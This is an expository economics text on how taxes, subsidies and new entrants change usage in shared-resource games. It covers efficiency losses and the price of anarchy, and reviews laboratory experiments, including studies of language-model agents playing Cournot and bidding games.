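A small increase in t directly raises user 1's marginal payoff by r_1 per unit of t. It also raises user 2's best response by r_2/(2b) per unit of t, and each extra unit user 2 uses lowers user 1's marginal payoff by b. The net effect on user 1's marginal payoff is therefore r_1 − r_2/2, and for user 2 it is r_2 − r_1/2. Both users increase their usage only if each outside return is less than twice the other. If one is exactly twice the other, the user with the lower return doesn't change their usage.

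Suppose a = 13, b = 1, and the outside returns are 1 and 3. At t = 0, the equilibrium is (4.67, 2.67). Raising t to 0.5 cuts the returns to 0.5 and 1.5.

| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old equilibrium | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| Direct effect | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Indirect effect | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Usage after both effects | 4.54 | 3.29 |
| New equilibrium | 4.5 | 3.5 |

User 1's outside option was already poor, so halving its return changes little. User 2 loses three times as much by staying out, so it uses the resource more, and user 1 responds by using it less. Total usage rises from 7.33 to 8.

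A regulator who wants to reduce fishing might double the return on outside work, for instance by subsidising other jobs. Total usage would fall from 8 to 7.33, but user 1 would fish slightly more. A tax of τ on each unit of usage avoids this problem because it changes both users' incentives by the same amount, so each cuts usage by τ/3 as long as both stay active. How high the tax should be depends on what counts as efficient use.

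### More than two users

For smooth payoffs, the same comparison works with any number of users. Let u_i be user i's payoff. A small increase in t passes the test if, for every user i,

∂²u_i/∂x_i∂t + Σ_(n≠i) (∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_n) × d_n > 0,

where d_n is the direct effect on user n's best response per unit of t. The first term is positive and every term in the sum is negative or zero. An analyst needs to know how users respond near the old equilibrium, but doesn't have to solve for the new one.

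With many users, the sum can get large. Suppose four identical users in the running example receive a subsidy of 1 per unit, which raises the net return from 12 − X to 13 − X. The direct effect raises each user's use from 2.4 units to 2.9, but the best response to three others at 2.9 is only 2.15. This is below the original 2.4, so the test fails, even though each user's use rises to 2.6 units at the new equilibrium. The indirect effect in the test is too large because it is calculated as if the others carried out their full initial increase, while in equilibrium they increase their use by less.

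So a failed test is often inconclusive. The test gives the right sign for small changes when there are two users whose best responses are smooth and have slopes above −1. In the running example, the two effects cancel exactly when there are three identical users, and the test fails for any uniform subsidy when there are more.

The condition works better in Roy and Sabarwal's tournament example. Three players each choose a probability of success, at a cost that rises with its square. If several succeed, each has an equal chance of getting the reward. A higher reward encourages each player to try harder, but the others' extra effort makes winning less likely. For player 1, the condition reduces to (1 − x_2)(1 − x_3) > 0, so a higher reward makes all three compete harder as long as nobody is certain to succeed. Costs can differ between players, and the result extends to any number of them.

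### Why the total is easier to predict

In the subsidy example, we could have predicted the rise in total usage without knowing either user's outside return. *Aggregate comparative statics* (Acemoglu and Jensen, 2013) develops this idea for aggregative games. Total usage is a single number, so it must rise, fall or stay the same even when one user's usage goes up and another's goes down.

A total X is an equilibrium total when the users' backward replies add up to X. Suppose each reply is unique and changes continuously with X. If a change raises some users' incentives, it raises their replies at any given total. At the old largest equilibrium total, the replies now add up to at least that total, while at very high totals they still add up to less than the total. By continuity, the replies must add up to exactly the total either at the old equilibrium or somewhere above it, so the largest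 equilibrium total can't have fallen. A similar argument from below shows that the smallest can't have fallen either.

This argument doesn't depend on which users were affected or by how much, and it doesn't require best responses to fall. It mainly requires that payoffs are smooth and single-peaked, and that a user's marginal payoff falls when that user's own usage rises while the total stays fixed. Acemoglu and Jensen call this last condition uniform local solvability, and it has to hold only where the marginal payoff is zero. For payoffs of the form x_i A(X) − c_i(x_i), it means A′(X) < c_i″(x_i), which keeps the slope of a best response above −1.

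They also prove results for games of strategic substitutes without smooth payoffs. These results allow for fixed costs and for usage that comes in whole units, but they apply only to narrower questions.

| Change | Main condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use more of the resource | Strategic substitutes | The users' smallest and largest equilibrium totals fall |
| One user's incentive rises | Strategic substitutes | That user's smallest and largest equilibrium usages rise, and the others' corresponding totals fall |
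| A new user enters | Strategic substitutes | The existing users' smallest and largest equilibrium totals fall |
| Any users' incentives rise | Uniform local solvability | The smallest and largest equilibrium totals rise |
| A new user enters | Uniform local solvability | The smallest and largest equilibrium totals, including the new user, rise |

"Rise" and "fall" here include staying the same.

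### A shock to the aggregate

Acemoglu and Jensen say a change "hits the aggregator" if it affects users in the same way as extra usage by someone else. For example, a foreign fleet that takes t units from the fishery lowers the net return in the running example to 12 − X − t, where X is still the original users' total. If there are two original users and the fleet takes 3 units, each user cuts back from 4 units to 3. Their total falls from 8 to 6, but the overall load, including the fleet's catch, rises to 9.

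The same result applies to voluntary contributions to a public good. If the state starts supplying some of the good, total private contributions fall, provided that people spend more on their own consumption as they get richer.

When the average return falls in a straight line, a uniform tax on usage is also a shock of this kind. In the running example, a tax of 3 lowers the net return exactly as the fleet does. An analyst can therefore predict the effect of a tax even if users pay licence fees. If the average return is curved, a tax and a fleet have different effects, and the analyst has to check uniform local solvability instead.

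In the earlier example with three users and a fixed cost of 10, total usage is 6 at the equilibria with one active user and 8 at those with two. If a fleet takes 1 unit, these totals fall to 5.5 and 7.33. But if one user was active before and two are active afterwards, total usage rises from 6 to 7.33. The theorem allows this because it compares only the smallest equilibrium totals before and after the change, and likewise the largest, so it does not rule out a move from one kind of equilibrium to another.

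If the fleet takes 3 units, two active users can no longer cover their fixed costs. The remaining equilibria each have one active user and a total of 4.5, so the largest equilibrium total jumps down from 8. The theorem still holds, but methods that differentiate the equilibrium conditions would miss a jump like this.

### A shock to one user

If cheaper fuel lowers user 1's cost by 3 per unit in the two-user running example, the equilibrium moves from (4, 4) to (6, 3). User 1's net payoff rises from 16 to 36, while user 2's falls from 16 to 9. Acemoglu and Jensen show that this pattern holds generally in aggregative games of strategic substitutes where users harm one another. Comparing corresponding extreme equilibria, they find that a change that directly benefits one user and raises that user's incentive to use the resource leaves that user better off and at least one other user no better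 off.

Their proof for any number of users reduces the game to two sides:

1. Hold user 1's usage fixed. To the others, an increase in it is like a larger foreign fleet, so it lowers their total.
2. Treat the others as a single opponent who responds with this total. Each side now does less when the other does more.
3. As in the two-user existence proof, count what the others hold back, which turns the two sides into complements. The shock to user 1 pushes both upward, so user 1 uses more and the others hold back more.

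This result applies only to user 1's smallest and largest equilibrium usages. Take the earlier payoff x_i(12 − x_i − 3x_j), which has equilibria at (6, 0), (0, 6) and (2.4, 2.4). If user 1 gains an extra 1 per unit, the first becomes (6.5, 0) and the second stays the same, as the theorem predicts. The third becomes (2, 3), so user 1 uses less even though using more has become more attractive. An analyst who applied the theorem to the equilibrium with equal usage would wrongly predict that user 1 would use more.

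### A perverse response

A user who gains a stronger incentive to use the resource may end up using less of it, even when the equilibrium is unique. Acemoglu and Jensen warn that later rounds of responses can outweigh the first, so that both that user's usage and total usage fall. When best responses are continuous and the equilibrium is unique, the affected user's usage can fall only if there are at least three users.

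Suppose three users can each use up to 10 units and have these best responses, cut off at 0 and 10:

- User 1 chooses 2Y_1 − 8.
- User 2 chooses 26 − 3Y_2.
- User 3 chooses 7 − Y_3/2.

The only equilibrium is (4, 2, 4). If a subsidy raises user 1's best response by half a unit, whatever the others do, the only equilibrium becomes (3.5, 0.5, 5). User 1's usage falls from 4 to 3.5, and total usage falls from 10 to 9.

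This game violates the assumption of strategic substitutes, because user 1 wants to use more when the others use more. If all three users' best responses fell as the others used more, the subsidy could not lower user 1's usage. Total usage falls because user 2 cuts back by 3 units for each unit the others add, which violates a different condition, uniform local solvability.

In a contest for a fixed prize, best responses can also rise or fall, but the contest meets uniform local solvability, so total effort is still predictable. Acemoglu and Jensen show that a larger prize, a lower cost for any contestant or a new entrant raises total effort in a broad class of contests. The effect on an individual contestant depends on whether they are "dominant", which in the simple contest described earlier means making at least half of the total effort.

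Suppose two users compete for a prize of 100 and user 1's effort costs 1 per unit. If user 2's cost falls from 2 to 1.5, user 1, who is dominant, raises their effort from 22.2 to 24. If user 2's cost falls from 1 to 0.5, user 2 becomes dominant and user 1 lowers their effort from 25 to 22.2. Total effort rises in both cases, from 33.3 to 40 in the first and from 50 to 66.7 in the second.

The method can also handle choices with several dimensions. In another of Acemoglu and Jensen's applications, firms choose both how much to produce and how much to invest in technology that lowers production costs. If a firm's production cost is jointly convex in output and technology, making technology cheaper for one firm raises total output.

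### What happens when a new user arrives

When a third user joins the running example, each incumbent cuts back from 4 units to 3. Their combined cut of 2 units offsets two thirds of the newcomer's 3 units, so total usage rises only from 8 to 9. Each incumbent's net payoff falls from 16 to 9.

A newcomer affects the incumbents as a foreign fleet would, so strategic substitutes alone imply that the incumbents' combined usage falls. Uniform local solvability guarantees that they cut back by less than the newcomer adds, so total usage rises.

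Fixed costs show why we need both. Suppose user 1 in the two-user example must pay 14 for a licence and user 2 pays nothing. Using 4 units each is an equilibrium, since user 1 nets 2 after paying for the licence. Then a third user arrives with a small boat, which needs no licence and can use at most 1 unit. If user 1 stayed, users 1 and 2 would use 3.67 units each, and user 1 would earn 13.44, less than the licence fee. User 1 therefore leaves, and user 2 expands from 4 units to 5.5. Total usage falls from 8 to 6.5, even though the new user uses the full 1 unit.

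The incumbents' combined usage has fallen from 8 to 5.5, as the theorem on entry predicts, but one incumbent uses more than before. Before entry, the game also had an equilibrium in which user 1 stayed out and user 2 used 6 units. Entry therefore raises the smallest equilibrium total from 6 to 6.5 and lowers the largest from 8 to 6.5.

Economies of scale can have a similar effect when all users are identical. *On the Effects of Entry in Cournot Markets* (Amir and Lambson, 2000) shows that adding firms raises total output and lowers the market price if the price declines faster with output than marginal cost does. If marginal cost declines faster, adding firms can reduce total output and raise the price. For a shared resource, the corresponding comparison is between A′(X) and c″(x), as in uniform local solvability.

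The payoff x_i(12 − x_i − 3Y_i), where Y_i is the other users' total use, has economies of scale this strong. If all n users stay active and use the same amount, each uses 12/(3n − 1) units.

| Number of users | Usage of each, running example | Total | Usage of each, economies of scale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 1.09 | 4.36 |

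Each new user causes the existing users to reduce their use, which raises their marginal costs and leads them to cut back further. When the third user arrives, the first two reduce their combined use by 1.8 units and the newcomer adds 1.5, so total use falls by 0.3 units.

Users probably wouldn't behave this way in practice. In this example, the equilibria with several active users are unstable. If one user gets slightly ahead, the others cut back by more than that user adds, and this continues until only one user remains, using 6 units. A newcomer who then finds the resource occupied stays out, so the total doesn't change. The licence example is more convincing, because users who took turns responding to the small boat would reach the lower total.

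Amir and Lambson find that profit per firm falls with entry under both sets of conditions, but that output per firm can rise when the price falls. Seade's *On the Effects of Entry* (1980) had given necessary and sufficient conditions for output per firm to rise or fall, and called a rise "perverse". For example, if the average return is X^(−1.5) and each unit costs 1, two users use about 0.198 units each, while three use about 0.210 each. With two users, each accounts for half of total usage, too large a share for their choices to be strategic substitutes under this return. Each incumbent would respond to a small increase in others' usage by using more, so the theorem that entry lowers incumbents' usage does not apply.

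### Choosing which result to use

1. If you can solve for the equilibrium before and after the change, do that. You will get the size of the effect as well as its direction.
2. If users do not respond to a common total, apply Roy and Sabarwal's comparison of direct and indirect effects to each user. With more than two users, treat a failure as inconclusive.
3. If payoffs depend on own usage and total usage, and you want to predict the total, check uniform local solvability. When it holds, stronger incentives for any group of users raise the total, and so does entry.
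4. If fixed costs or whole units rule that out, check that best responses fall. You can then predict the effect of outside use on the users' total, of a shock to one user on that user and on the rest, and of entry on the incumbents' total. A subsidy to several users at once is not covered unless it works like a change in outside use.
5. To predict one user's response, find that user's backward reply at the new total. If the reply falls as the total rises, a user whom the change does not affect directly will cut back when the total goes up.
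6. If there are several equilibria, apply the results for totals only to the smallest and largest, and ask separately whether the change might move users from one equilibrium to another.

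## Comparing equilibrium usage with efficient and observed usage

Whether a fall in total usage is an improvement depends on how much usage is best. In the running example, the users' payoffs add up to X(12 − X), where X is total usage, however they divide that usage between them. This sum peaks at 36 when X is 6, which is also the usage a single user would choose if they had the resource to themselves.

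At equilibrium, n users have a total of 12n/(n + 1), and each unit earns 12 − X, which is 12/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives the joint payoff,

144n/(n + 1)².

| Users | Equilibrium total | Joint payoff | Share of the best payoff | Tax per unit that restores a total of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 89% | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 75% | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 56% | 4.8 |
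| 10 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 33% | 5.4 |

Each row has a unique equilibrium, which users reach by taking turns responding to one another. At equilibrium, ten users still lose two thirds of what they could earn from the resource.

As n grows, the total approaches 12 and the joint payoff approaches zero. Economists call this rent dissipation, where rent means what the resource earns beyond the users' outside return. Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) describe an older theory, associated with Scott Gordon's work of 1954, in which users look only at the average return and keep adding units until all the rent is gone. Users at a Nash equilibrium stop sooner because they take into account the loss that each added unit causes on their own units. When there are fewer users, each one takes into account more of the total loss.

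### A tax on usage

The loss arises because each user ignores how much an extra unit lowers the others' combined payoff, which is Y_i in the running example. When two users are at 4 units each, a small increase by one has no effect at the margin on that user's own payoff but lowers the other's by 4 per unit.

A tax can make users pay for this harm. If n users share the efficient total of 6 equally, the others hold 6(n − 1)/n units, so the tax per unit should be

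6(n − 1)/n.

A tax of τ lowers the net return to 12 − τ − X and the equilibrium total to n(12 − τ)/(n + 1), which equals the efficient total of 6 at this rate. The tax has to match the harm at the efficient total, not at the untaxed equilibrium. With two users, the harm at the untaxed equilibrium is 4 per unit, and a tax of 4 would cut the total to 5.33, which is below the efficient total.

Users lose from the tax unless they get the money back. With two users and a tax of 3, each uses 3 units and keeps 9, compared with 16 before the tax. The tax raises 18, so if the regulator returns 9 to each user, each ends up with 18. A tax of 3 works only if a user's refund does not depend on what that user pays in. If the regulator instead splits the revenue equally, each user expects to get back 1/n of their own tax, so the rate has to be 6 for any number of users.

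A uniform tax can correct total usage without correcting who uses the resource. In the earlier fishery, the outside returns are 1 for user 1 and 3 for user 2. Because user 2 earns more elsewhere, the best arrangement gives user 1 all 6 units and yields a joint payoff of 36, compared with 28.9 in equilibrium. As long as both users are active, user 1 uses exactly 2 units more than user 2 under any uniform tax, and the best such tax, 2.75, raises the joint payoff only to 32.25.

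Ambec, Garapin and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing Regulations to Protect the Commons*, tested a fee and subsidy scheme in the laboratory against tradable and non-tradable quotas. In theory, all three would cut usage to the same target without hurting anyone. In the experiment, they cut usage by similar amounts, though with more variance under the fee, and none made every user better off. The fee was better than tradable quotas at selecting the most efficient users.

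### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists measure the loss from selfish choices by the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. For costs, it is the highest equilibrium cost divided by the lowest achievable cost. For payoffs, we can divide the best joint payoff by the lowest equilibrium joint payoff, so that a ratio of 1 means no loss in both cases. In the running example, the ratio for n users is (n + 1)²/(4n), which is 1.125 for two users, about 3 for ten, and grows without limit as n increases.

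When there are several equilibria, the price of anarchy compares the best possible joint payoff with the payoff at the worst equilibrium. In the earlier example with three users and a fixed cost of 10, the joint payoff is 26, the best possible, at the equilibria with one active user and 12 at those with two. The price of anarchy is therefore 26/12, or about 2.2, even though some equilibria are efficient.

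In some games, the loss of efficiency at equilibrium is limited. In Johari and Tsitsiklis's *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (2004), users share a network link of fixed capacity. Each user pays a bid and receives capacity in proportion to it. A user's utility rises with the capacity they receive, at a constant or diminishing rate. Users would divide the link efficiently if they ignored their own effect on the price, but when they take it into account, their total utility at equilibrium is at least three quarters of the maximum.

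Suppose the whole link is worth 100 to one user and 50 to each of a great many others, and each user's utility is proportional to their share of the link. The efficient allocation gives the first user the whole link, for a total utility of 100. At equilibrium, that user stops at about half the link, because bidding more would also raise the price of the half they already have. The first user then gets a utility of about 50 and the others get about 25 in total, so a quarter of the efficient total is lost.

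With identical users, this is the same game as the contest for a fixed prize in earlier sections. In that contest, two users together spend 50 on effort to win a prize of 100, so half the prize's value is lost. Johari and Tsitsiklis do not count bids as a loss because the network operator receives the money.

This choice can reverse the conclusion about the running example. *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2006) studies users who choose quantities and pay a price equal to the link's marginal cost. If each unit is worth 12 to every user and the price is X, a user's payoff is 12x_i − x_iX, as in the running example. But the link's own cost is only X²/2, and the operator keeps the rest of what users pay. Utility minus the link's cost is 12X − X²/2, which is largest at X = 12. By this measure, two users use too little. Their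 total of 8 achieves 89 per cent of the maximum, while ten users achieve 99 per cent.

Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the loss of surplus is at most one third for links whose marginal cost rises linearly. The loss is close to one third when one user values each unit at 12 and a great many small users value it at 8. The first user takes about 4 units and the others take about 4 in total, for a surplus of 48 out of a possible 72.

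Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018) extend the 2004 bidding model to a link whose capacity can grow at a cost. They assume that marginal cost starts at zero and rises at a constant or increasing rate, and find an efficiency loss of at most 34 per cent.

An analyst therefore has to decide who, if anyone, gains when the return to users falls. If boats catch fewer fish because the ground is crowded, nobody receives what they lose, whereas a higher price paid by users is income for whoever charges it.

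### Queues with no limit on the loss

In the model of Kishor and Niyogi, each user has a fixed load of jobs to split over several servers, so the model falls outside the standard test for strategic substitutes. Jobs arrive at random, and service times are exponentially distributed. Each user minimises the average response time of their own jobs, and the social cost is the average response time over all users' jobs. Kishor and Niyogi prove that the price of anarchy is unbounded.

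The proof uses one fast server and many slow ones, with a load close to total capacity. With ten servers, for example, the fast one can process 1 job a second and the other nine 0.01 each. A great many small users together send 1.04 jobs a second, about 95 per cent of capacity.

At equilibrium, response times are almost equal on all the servers, because users would move jobs away from a slower one. The spare capacity of 0.05 jobs a second spreads evenly over the ten servers, and every job takes about 200 seconds. Someone who controlled all the jobs would move only 2 per cent of them from the fast server to the slow ones. Jobs would then take 38 seconds on the fast server and 380 on the slow ones, with an average of about 60. Users won't do this on their own, because anyone waiting 380 seconds on a slow server would rather use the fast one.

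The price of anarchy is about 3.3 in this example. With a hundred servers built to the same recipe, it is about 29.

Kishor and Niyogi also give two small examples, each with two users and two servers that can process 8.5 and 0.6 jobs a second. The loss is less than half a per cent in both. In one of them, neither user sends jobs to the slow server, although the best allocation would send it a few. The unbounded result needs many servers of very different speeds, many users and hardly any spare capacity, so it is little help in estimating the loss in a typical system.

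One proposed penalty gives response times on faster servers more weight in each user's objective. When users are identical, the penalty moves load towards the slower servers. This may not lower the total cost, because the load might move too far or to the wrong servers. The cost provably falls if every server's load moves the same fraction of the way towards its efficient level.

### Common-pool experiments

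Laboratory experiments can test the equilibrium prediction directly because the experimenter chooses the payoffs. In *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource*, Walker, Gardner and Ostrom (1990) found that groups of only eight dissipated much of the rent. Their team later ran a long series of such experiments. *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource* (Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues, 2014) compiles results from sessions published in 1992 and 1994.

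In these sessions, groups of eight played the token game, in which each token put into the shared resource earns a net return of 18 − 0.25X. A total of 36 tokens maximizes the joint payoff, but the equilibrium total is 64, or 8 tokens each. As in the running example, the equilibrium yields 4n/(n + 1)² of the maximum joint payoff, which is 40 per cent for eight users.

Each person had 10 tokens a round in one version and 25 in the other. The equilibrium is the same in both, because nobody wants to use more than 8 tokens when the others use 8 each. Each version had three sessions without communication.

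| | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 11–15 | Rounds 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total usage, 10 tokens each | 61 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Share of the best rent | 52% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Total usage, 25 tokens each | 75 | 72 | 69 | 65 |
| Share of the best rent | −22% | −3% | 17% | 34% |

The groups with 25 tokens at first earned less than if they had not used the resource at all. Having more tokens let them overshoot further, and they took about ten rounds longer to get close to 64.

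The two versions together are much better evidence for the equilibrium than either would be alone. The equilibrium total of 64 is 80 per cent of the tokens in the first version, and people might put in about that share whatever the payoffs. But 64 is only 32 per cent of the tokens in the second version, and the groups approached it from above instead of from below.

Buckley and colleagues also report on groups of twelve with 28 tokens each and a different return. The formula predicts that twelve users will earn 28 per cent of the best rent. These groups earned 38 per cent in the first five rounds, then 29 and 27 per cent.

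Individual choices fit less well. According to the experimental-economics site EconPort, people in the eight-person experiments did not follow the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone invests 8 tokens. Because only whole tokens could be invested, there are also equilibria in which some people invest 7 and equally many invest 9, but these explain only small differences between people. A group total near 64 therefore doesn't show that each person was responding optimally to the rest, since some may have invested too much while others invested too little.

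The totals may be enough for an analyst who wants to know how crowded a resource will be, but they are not enough to predict who earns what or who would leave if a licence became more expensive.

### What talking changed

In other sessions, people played ten rounds in silence and then talked before every later round. Their agreements were not binding, so the equilibrium of a single round was still 64 tokens. The four groups whose members had 10 tokens each and talked face to face earned 97 per cent of the maximum rent in the first five rounds of talking and 100 per cent in the last five. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom notes that this effect of "cheap talk" contradicts the game-theoretic prediction.

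The six groups with 25 tokens did worse, earning 71, 79 and then 62 per cent. Ostrom and her co-authors explained that large endowments make an agreement more fragile, because it takes fewer people to ruin it. The payoffs support this explanation. Suppose all eight people agree to use an average of 4.5 tokens each, and one breaks the agreement. With an endowment of 10 tokens, that person can use at most 10, which reduces each of the others' rent by about 15 per cent. With 25 tokens, the best response is to use about 20, which reduces it by about 43 per cent.

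The groups of twelve talked through a chat window and earned 65, 46 and 39 per cent of the maximum rent. By the last five rounds, their usage did not differ significantly from the equilibrium. This result cannot be attributed to group size alone, because the medium and the range of choices also differed. Buckley and colleagues suggest an experiment that would give both designs the same number of options.

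### Markets with two to five firms

In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) varied the number of firms in otherwise similar Cournot experiments. With two firms, they found some collusion, meaning that firms produced less than the equilibrium amount and so kept the price up. Three firms tended to produce the equilibrium amount. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced the equilibrium amount or more.

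Later work mostly supports this pattern. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) cites a 2015 study by Roux and Thöni that replicated the difference between two firms and four, and a 2018 study by Fonseca and colleagues in which output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues found in 2014 that two firms colluded more often than three when they couldn't communicate, but the difference was not significant among the managers in their sample.

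More time does not seem to be enough to make four firms collude. One experiment found that output was very competitive for the first 25 to 50 periods but slowly became collusive over 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated it and found the same for two firms. None of their markets with four firms became permanently collusive, even after 1,200 periods, and average output in those markets always stayed above the equilibrium.

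For boats on a shared fishing ground, the restraint that economists call collusion would be good management. In the two-user running example, it would lower total usage from 8 towards 6. The experiments suggest that two users might achieve this without communicating, but that a group of four probably wouldn't.

### Language models as users

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play against each other in the bidding game for a link of fixed capacity and in a Cournot game with payoff bx_i − x_iX. The Cournot game is the running example when b is 12. Each agent ran in a separate session and could not see the others' instructions, reasoning or valuations.

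The outcome depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise only their current-round profit ended up at the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total profit over several rounds changed their choices very slowly, and their final choices depended on their initial ones.

The bidding game also had a cooperative prompt, and agents who received it came close to the best joint payoff in ten-round trials. But the prompt included an explanation that everyone gains if all bids fall by the same factor. It also included instructions to aim for low bids, signal this by bidding well below the Nash equilibrium, match an opponent who bid low and punish one who didn't. The trials therefore show that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but they are much weaker evidence that it would think of one without these instructions.

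In a two-agent Cournot game with b = 15, the equilibrium is 5 units each and the best equal split is 3.75. Both agents started at 5. One dropped to 4 and then to 3.75, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. This raised each agent's payoff from 25 to about 28 a round.

Yao and colleagues then set the opponent's choice themselves. When they raised it to 5.625, the agent went up to 5, and when they lowered it to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. Cooperation broke down near the end of the game. The agent went up to 4.5 in the ninth round, and play in the last round was an exact best response.

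The study used three measures of cooperation: the agents' payoffs compared with the best attainable ones, their written reasoning, and the weight each agent seemed to put on the other's payoff. This weight rose from 0 to 1 as each agent's usage fell from 5 units to 3.75. The weight is a useful summary of the agents' choices, but because it was calculated from those choices, it isn't separate evidence of a motive.

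With more than two agents, cooperation emerged when everyone could see each agent's choice. When agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though others' choices affect an agent's payoff only through that total. A theorist would treat the two versions as almost the same game. The agents apparently needed to see individual choices to cooperate, and they would need the same information to reward or punish anyone. When their valuations differed greatly, they abruptly switched to something close to best responses.

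*Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* (Samoylenko, 2026) examines whether language models can follow a cooperative rule in a commons game about shared computing resources. At a Kantian equilibrium, users consider what would happen if everyone acted by the same rule. In the running example, a user who imagines everyone scaling their usage up or down together would want a total of 6. Samoylenko found that models could reproduce this kind of reasoning, but the results were sensitive to the wording of the agents' instructions, and weaker models sometimes appeared more effective.

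### Interpreting a departure from equilibrium

Usage below the equilibrium may reflect repeated play. Suppose two users in the running example agree on 3 units each, and go back to 4 for good if either breaks the agreement. A user who breaks it earns 20.25 in that round and 16 in each later round, instead of 18 in every round. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least 9/17, or about 53 per cent. A sharp rise in usage just before a known last round is a sign that users had been holding back for this reason, and the language-model agents showed such a rise.

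For n users, the required chance is

(n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n),

which is still only 61 per cent for four. So a stronger temptation to cheat is probably not the main reason why four firms fail to collude when two succeed. It may be harder for four people to reach an understanding without talking, or to tell who has broken it.

Users may also care about one another. If each user in the running example gives the others' payoffs a weight of θ relative to their own, the equilibrium total becomes

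12n/(n + 1 + θ(n − 1)).

This is the selfish total when θ is 0 and the efficient total when θ is 1. EconPort describes a field experiment that measured something similar. People in groups of eight each decided how much time to spend gathering firewood, which harmed the water quality they all valued. The researchers used the gap between a person's choice and their selfish best response to indicate how that person balanced their own interests against the group's.

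Imitation can explain usage above the equilibrium, as in the markets with four firms, but concern for others can't. Everyone in the running example earns the same net return per unit, so as long as that return is positive, the heaviest user earns the most. Users who copy the highest earner will push the total up towards 12, where the rent disappears. *Subject-specific Performance Information can worsen the Tragedy of the Commons* reports an experiment that compared best responses with several rules of imitation, and its title states the finding. A regulator who publishes each boat's earnings to help skippers make better decisions could therefore increase overfishing.

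The third possibility is that the analyst has the payoffs wrong. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the money payoffs, although people may misunderstand them. In a real fishery, the model may leave out a cost, such as the risk of going out in bad weather. Suppose two users each take 3.5 units instead of the predicted 4. This usage fits exactly if they give each other's payoffs a weight of about 0.43, but it fits equally well if they are entirely selfish and face a hidden cost of 1.5 per unit, which lowers the net return to 10.5 − X.

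An analyst can distinguish the two explanations if the number of users changes. With five users, the first explanation predicts a total of about 7.8 and the second predicts 8.75. Without a change like this, an analyst cannot infer how cooperative the users are from the gap between observed usage and the equilibrium.
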